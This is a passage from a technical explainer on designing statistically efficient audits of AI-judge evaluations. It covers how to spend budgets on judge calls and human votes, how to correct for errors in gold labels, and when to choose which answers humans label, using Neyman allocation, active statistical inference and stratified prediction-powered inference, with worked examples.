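Some methods save calls by repeating them mainly where the judge is inconsistent. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, start with a few calls on every answer, estimate how much the scores vary, and send most of the remaining calls to the answers whose scores vary most. Their method needed roughly half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to reach the same worst-case error over all answers. It also brought the average scores closer to human ratings, as the formula for repeated calls predicts.

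The error here is the distance from the judge's average score over infinitely many calls, which Saha and colleagues assume is the true score. If a judge adds a point to every long answer, their method gives a very precise estimate of the inflated score.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the idea to judges with different prices. In their model, the best judge for each answer is the one with the lowest product of price and noise variance. They assume that judges are unbiased and independent, and suggest that this may be roughly true after calibration. If the assumption is false, the rule can fail badly. A cheap judge that passed nearly everything would have almost no noise, so following the rule would mean using it for almost every answer.

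Both methods are useful for scoring each answer separately, for example to select training data. In an audit with gold labels, they could raise ρ² no higher than the ceiling for repeated calls.

### One human vote per answer

Human votes vary as well, and evaluators often buy three or five per answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the gold label is supposed to measure. Suppose it is average opinion, the share of passes if every eligible rater voted on every answer. Write τ² for the variance between answers in the share of raters who would pass them, and ω² for the average variance between raters on the same answer. With n answers and m votes on each, all from randomly chosen raters, the variance of the average is

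(τ² + ω²/m)/n = (mτ² + ω²)/(nm).

The denominator on the right is the total number of votes. If only votes cost money, the budget fixes that number, and the variance is smallest when m is 1. A second vote on the same answer averages out some disagreement between raters, but a vote on a new answer does that and also averages out differences between answers.

Suppose two random raters would disagree on 8% of the answers in the audit. Then ω² is 0.04 and τ² is 0.12, which add up to the same 0.16 as before. Without a judge, a 3-point margin takes 683 votes at one vote per answer. At five votes per answer, it takes 546 answers and about 2,730 votes, which cost four times as much. With the stricter judge and unlimited judge calls, it takes 390 votes at one per answer and about 1,260 at five.

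Collecting more votes per item also makes the judge look better than it is for budgeting purposes. Its ρ² would be 0.54 instead of 0.43 when measured against an average of five votes, because averaging reduces the noise in the gold labels that no judge could predict. The audit would still need more than three times as many votes in total.

A fixed cost per answer changes the calculation. An expert may have to collect records or remove personal details before anyone can vote. If preparing an answer costs F and each vote costs c, the total cost is n(F + cm). Multiplying this by the variance and minimising over m gives

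m = √(Fω² / (cτ²)).

Since m must be a whole number, a second vote is worth buying once F/c exceeds 2τ²/ω². In the audit without a judge, preparing an answer would have to cost more than $30, the price of six votes. With the stricter judge, the threshold drops to about $13. The judge accounts for some of the variation between answers, so disagreement between raters makes up more of what remains. A judge call is also a fixed cost per answer, but 2 cents is far too little to justify a second vote.

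The votes must also come from many raters. If three people cast all of them, the result will depend on how strict those three are, no matter how many answers they read.

### A majority verdict as the target

Many evaluations replace the votes on each answer with a majority verdict, which changes the quantity they estimate. Suppose half of the answers would get a pass from every rater, and the other half would get a pass from 60% of raters. The average pass rate for individual votes is then 80%. Majorities of five would pass about 84% of the answers, and a majority of all raters would pass every one. An auditor who wants the majority pass rate can't estimate it just by collecting single votes on more answers, because the pass rate from single votes converges on 80%.

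Wang and Li simulated sets of 2,000 texts, with three possible categories, and estimated how two characteristics of a text affected the human verdict. With 500 human votes, one design labeled 500 texts once each, and the other collected five votes on each of 100 texts and took the most common category. With human labels alone, the estimated effects were typically off by 3.75 percentage points in the first design and 8.24 in the second.

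Wang and Li warn that the two designs estimate different quantities, so these errors aren't directly comparable. The true effects were about 40% larger for the five-vote verdict, because taking the most common category exaggerates moderate leanings. The five-vote design had 2.2 times the raw error, and about 1.6 times the error after scaling for that difference. The raw ratio is close to the square root of five, the increase expected from having a fifth as many texts. A five-vote verdict is still one category per text, so it varies from text to text almost as much as a single vote.

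Extra votes on the same item are justified when a contract or policy defines success by majority verdict, but they are a poor way to make an average more precise. Li and colleagues cite a related result by Dorner and Hardt that, for binary comparisons and under particular assumptions, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones if the budget is large enough.

### Errors in the gold labels themselves

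For questions of fact, the auditor usually wants to know whether an answer is correct, whatever most raters think. Raters are then instruments that can fail, and Choi and colleagues treat them just as they treat an AI judge. If p is the share of correct answers, the bias in the human pass rate is

(share of wrong answers that raters pass) × (1 − p) − (share of right answers that raters fail) × p.

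Suppose raters fail 5% of correct answers and pass 5% of incorrect ones. If 80% of answers are correct, the raters pass 77%. This 3-point bias is as large as the audit's margin, and the tuned estimate has the same bias because it corrects the judge towards the raters.

An auditor who knows the error rates can recover the true rate from the observed 0.77: (0.77 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.80. Dividing by 0.90 also increases the sampling error, so an audit without a judge would need about 933 labels instead of 683.

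Usually the auditor also has to estimate the error rates, using answers that experts have judged correct or wrong. Choi and colleagues show that uncertainty in those rates limits how far ordinary labels can shrink the margin. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers judged by experts, the margin would not fall below 3.9 points however many ordinary labels the auditor bought.

A more efficient approach is to have experts check a random sample of the answers that ordinary raters have labelled, and to treat the expert verdicts as the gold labels. The ordinary rater's labels are then used in the same way as a judge's. In the example, their ρ² with the truth is 0.73, so the tuned estimate needs at least 183 expert verdicts, compared with 250 for the backward calculation. The AI judge can remain as a third, cheaper source, since MultiPPI handles this kind of arrangement.

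Repeated votes help if the raters' errors are independent. A majority of three would then be wrong on 0.7% of answers, which would reduce the bias from 3 points to 0.4. The auditor needs a third vote only when the first two disagree, so each answer takes about 2.1 votes on average.

Choi and colleagues note that when the raters' reliability is unknown, one noisy label per answer generally isn't enough to determine the true accuracy without further assumptions. Repeated votes show how often raters disagree, but not which errors they share. If a false claim sounds right to most non-experts, a majority of them will accept it, so an auditor who expects such claims should spend the money on expert verdicts instead.

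## Whether to choose the items that humans label

Every plan so far picks answers for gold labels at random, so many of the labels go to answers on which the judge is almost certainly right. Of every 100 answers in the audit, the stricter judge passes 76, and humans agree on 72 of them. It fails the other 24, but humans would pass 8 of those. A gold label is therefore much more likely to correct the judge on a failed answer than on a passed one. Of the 390 labels that the audit needs with unlimited judge calls, about 280 would confirm a correct pass. The auditor could save labels by sending more of the failed answers to humans, as long as the estimate accounts for the uneven sampling.

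### The best labelling probabilities

The auditor sets a labelling probability π for each answer and sends the answer to a human with that probability. As in the betting methods, the auditor divides each observed difference between the gold and judge labels by π, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

Write u for the expected squared difference between the gold label and the judge label on a given answer. With M judged answers, the variance of the estimate is

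(1/M) × [σ² − (average of u) + (average of u/π)].

Only the last term depends on which answers humans read. Raising π slightly for one answer lowers its u/π at a rate of u/π². If this rate were higher for one answer than for another, the auditor could reduce the variance without buying more labels by shifting some labelling probability from the second answer to the first. The best plan therefore has the same u/π² for every answer, which makes π proportional to √u, the typical size of the judge's error.

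Survey statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). It divides a sample among groups in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation. Arthur Bowley, an earlier pioneer of sampling, had required every unit to have the same chance of selection. Neyman relaxed that condition and so reduced the sample needed for a given precision, according to the history *Sample survey theory and methods*. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) applied the rule to individual items, using a machine-learning model's uncertainty as a guide to its unknown errors.

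The judge's verdicts already divide the audit's answers into two groups. The auditor replaces each verdict with the share of answers in that group that humans pass, then measures the typical error around that share.

| | Answers the judge passes | Answers the judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers | 76% | 24% |
| Share that humans pass | 94.7% | 33.3% |
| Typical error, √u | 0.22 | 0.47 |
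| Share of gold labels under random choice | 76% | 24% |
| Share of gold labels under the best rule | 60% | 40% |

With unlimited judge calls, the number of gold labels needed is proportional to the average of u when items are chosen at random, and to the square of the average of √u under the best rule. These values are 0.091 and 0.080, so the best rule reduces the number of labels needed by 12%, from 390 to 342.

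Proposition 2 of Angelopoulos and colleagues adds the price of judge calls and a cap, since no probability can exceed one. Where the cap doesn't bind, it sets

π = √(r × u / (σ² − average of u)),

which is their Proposition 1 with each answer's own expected error in place of the overall average. At the audit's prices, humans would read 5.4% of the passed answers and 11.4% of the failed ones. The audit would take about 361 gold labels and 5,300 judge calls and cost $1,910, which is about $250 less than the best random plan. Neither group comes near the cap. It matters when judge calls are expensive or when the judge is much less reliable on a few answers than on the rest. Humans then label all of those answers, and a search over possible thresholds finds where that treatment should begin.

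### How different the groups must be

Suppose the judge's typical error is k times as large in one group as in the other. The best rule then saves at most

((k − 1)/(k + 1))²

of the labels that random choice would need. It reaches this maximum when the groups' sizes are such that each gets half of the labels. The limit is 4% when k is 1.5, 11% when it is 2 and 25% when it is 3. In the audit k is 2.1, so the saving of 12% is nearly as large as it could be.

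Kim considers two groups of 500 answers, where the judge's ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and aims to match the precision of 200 human reviews. The cheapest plan takes 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in all. Reviewing 30% of the first group and 9% of the second also meets the target, but it takes 195 reviews because most of them are in the group where the judge is more reliable.

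That comparison overstates the importance of the choice, because the plan that needs 195 reviews misallocates them. Under Kim's formula, labelling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 reviews, only seven more than the best plan. The largest saving over uniform labelling that Kim reports is 12.9%, when ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is about 2%.

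Kim varies the rate because of a finding in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). The study compared expert ratings with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 21 questions, using 200 conversations in which one person supports another. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 with a median of 0.60, but half of the questions had a kappa between 0.49 and 0.70. If the squared kappa is a fair guide to ρ², varying the rate between two groups with kappas of 0.49 and 0.70 would save only about 1%, and even kappas of 0.17 and 0.86 would save only about 10%.

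The judge also tended to do badly on the questions that divided the experts. The correlation between the experts' agreement with one another and their agreement with the judge was 0.67. Experts agreed well on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings (a median kappa of 0.76) but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of them (0.29). Kumar and colleagues attribute the low agreement to unclear definitions. The best rule would assign extra labels to the vaguest questions, but rewording those questions might help more.

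Kim's formula assumes that gold labels vary equally in both groups, which is far from true when the auditor is looking for rare failures, such as dangerous answers that make up 1% of the total. As before, the judge fails 107 of every 1,000 answers, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. The typical error is 0.26 among the fails and 0.05 among the passes, so k is 5.6. To estimate the share of dangerous answers to within half a percentage point, the best rule needs about 761 gold labels, compared with 1,445 under random choice. Using the judge to choose which answers to label can therefore save nearly half of the labels, even when its scores hardly improve the estimate.

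The saving is less certain than it seems. About 457 of the 761 labels go to passed answers, and on average only one of those answers is dangerous. In about a third of audits, none would be, and the usual interval would then be too narrow. A more cautious interval for the passed answers would reduce the saving.

### Confident mistakes

An auditor can go beyond two groups and set each answer's probability of being labeled from the confidence that the judge reports. This is risky when the judge is confident and wrong. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 answers and reports near certainty on 2,000 of them, so the auditor gives each of those a 0.1% chance of being labeled by a human. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 20 of the 2,000. In about 98% of audits, humans see none of these mistakes, and the estimated pass rate is 0.2 points too high on average. In the other 2%, they usually see exactly one,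 which is counted as 1,000 mistakes and lowers the estimate by 10 points.

The 20 mistakes contribute 85% of the variance that a 3-point margin allows. The auditor may not notice, because the estimated variance looks normal in any audit where humans find none of them. Setting a minimum selection probability of 1% reduces their contribution to 8.5% and adds only about 18 labels.

Averaging the active probability with the uniform one gives similar protection. Zrnic and Candès choose the weights from earlier labelled data if they have any, and otherwise often give each half. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimate the best blend from a first batch in which humans label everything. They fit a model of the judge's errors to that batch and choose the blend with the lowest predicted variance. Because the error model may be wrong, they can also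 choose the blend with the lowest worst-case variance when the errors differ from the model's predictions by up to a set limit. In large samples, the estimated blend is never worse than purely active or purely uniform labelling if it comes close to the true best blend. The method is sensitive to the limit, which Li and colleagues choose by cross-validation.

Blending also makes up for a missing square root. For pass/fail labels, Zrnic and Candès start from probabilities proportional to the model's chance of error, but the best rule uses the square root of that chance. An answer with a 10% chance of error should be about 3.2 times as likely to get a gold label as one with a 1% chance, not ten times. If π is proportional to u, then u/π is the same for every answer and its average is the same as under uniform labelling, so even perfectly accurate confidence scores would save no labels.

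In the audit's two groups, choosing items with probabilities proportional to the squared error would need 390 labels, the same as random choice. Averaging those probabilities equally with the uniform rate would bring the number back to about 342. Li and colleagues also tried a geometric blend, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities. At the halfway point, this blend takes the square root that the original probabilities lacked. The geometric blend was the best of the three they compared on a survey about the 2020 US presidential election, and they recommend it as the default.

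In the first experiments by Zrnic and Candès, active labelling needed about 25% fewer labels than uniform labelling to estimate how many people approved of each presidential candidate's political messaging. It saved 20–25% in a study of protein structure and over 60% in estimating how income changes with age in census data. The census figure is a poor guide to an audit because it comes from estimating a regression coefficient, and the labelling rule also favoured the people with the most influence on that coefficient, whereas every answer counts equally in an average.

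These savings depended on a well-trained model. When Zrnic and Candès trained the model on only ten people, active labelling did worse than uniform labelling, and their figures imply that it needed about a sixth more labels. When they retrained the model as labels came in, active labelling saved 30–35% over uniform labelling. Part of that saving came from better predictions, because uniform labelling still used the original model.

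In the closest test to an AI judge, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts humans would label for political leaning, politeness and misinformation. Purely active labelling often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident and the labelling probabilities became very small. Their blend of active and uniform labelling was essentially never worse than uniform labelling and sometimes much better.

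### Which signs of error are useful

AAELI, Gao and colleagues' sequential method, uses gold labels to learn which items' human labels are hard to predict. To measure how much this helps, they replaced the learned rule with each of four others and kept the rest of the method fixed. The first rule sampled items uniformly. The second favoured items whose average judge score was close to one half, and the third favoured items on which three judges disagreed. The fourth used the true uncertainty of each human label, which is known only in a simulation.

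The learned rule performed nearly as well as the rule that had access to the truth. It needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform labelling to reach an interval with a total width of 0.06. Choosing items by judge uncertainty did about as well as uniform labelling, and choosing them by disagreement did much worse.

The comparison understates how useful the judges' scores can be for choosing items. The uncertainty rule multiplied the average score by one minus itself, which gives a variance rather than a standard deviation. Even perfectly calibrated scores would have done no better than uniform labelling under that rule. The simulation also used a feature to determine which fifth of the items would be nearly unpredictable. This feature barely affected the judges' scores, but the learned rule had it as a direct input. An auditor might be able to use an answer's topic or language in a similar way.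 Gao and colleagues ran this comparison only on simulated data, which they designed to contain both easy and hard items.

With a fixed budget in the same simulation, active statistical inference gave intervals at most 0.001 narrower than uniform labelling did. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found small gains on two real datasets, and they say the gains were small because the judge's estimated uncertainty hardly varied.

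They see more promise in better estimates of the judge's error, since a rule based on the true errors did far better. But that rule used the actual difference between the two raters on each item, which can't be calculated without the labels the rule was meant to save. No estimate made beforehand could match it when humans vary on similar answers. AAELI's benchmark used only the uncertainty of each human label, so it is a fairer measure of how much could still be gained.

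A separate calculation shows how much the audit might gain from better information about errors. Suppose the judge makes the same 120 mistakes per 1,000 answers, but also marks each verdict "sure" or "unsure". The sure verdicts are 500 passes, of which 5 are wrong, and 100 fails, of which 10 are wrong. The unsure verdicts are 260 passes, of which 35 are wrong, and 140 fails, of which 70 are wrong.

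| What the auditor knows about each answer | Gold labels, random choice | Gold labels, best rule |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict | 390 | 342 |
| The verdict and whether the judge is sure | 338 | 243 |

The extra information saves 52 labels even when the answers are chosen at random, because it improves the prediction. Choosing which answers to label saves another 95. At $5 per label, going from 342 labels to 243 saves about $500, twice as much as going from random choice to choosing by verdict alone.

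### Whether the gain repays the trouble

For an ordinary audit, choosing items by the judge's verdict saves about $250 when a gold label costs $5 and about $2,400 when it costs $50. The auditor can get this saving by drawing one random sample from the passed answers and another from the failed ones, then weighting the two averages by group size, without setting a labelling probability for every answer. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch and Maynez, 2024) develops this approach for groups of any kind and gives valid intervals for it. Fisch and Maynez expect it to help when the judge's performance varies between groups. Because no group has a tiny labelling probability, a single mistake can't greatly distort the estimate.

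With the stricter judge, the division of labels can be rough, since giving the failed answers anywhere from 24% to 58% of the gold labels does at least as well as random choice. There is much less room for error with the lenient judge. The best rule lowers the number of labels needed only from 437 to 426, and labeling equal numbers of passes and fails would raise it to about 560. The auditor therefore needs a pilot to see how the judge errs before choosing items by verdict.

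A plan halfway between random choice and the best rule is a sensible precaution. For the stricter judge, it needs about 352 labels, which keeps roughly four fifths of the best rule's saving over random choice. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* examines the same compromise in surveys, where halfway is the usual choice. It proves that small departures from the best compromise make little difference.

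Uneven labelling also makes the labels harder to use for other purposes. Anyone who averaged the 342 gold labels without weights would report a pass rate of about 70%, ten points too low, so the sampling probabilities must be stored with the labels. If the auditor later changes the judge or wants results by language, the labels may be concentrated on the wrong items. Labels chosen for another purpose can also be unsuitable for the audit. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of annotations needed to measure a judge's reliability by 32.5%, but its method sacrifices unbiased estimates by design.

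For most audits, the two-group plan is worth using once a pilot has shown that the judge is much less reliable on one kind of verdict. A rule that sets each answer's chance of being labeled is harder to justify for a saving of around 10%. That rule makes more sense when experts are expensive, when failures are rare, or when earlier labels show that the judge's confidence predicts its mistakes.
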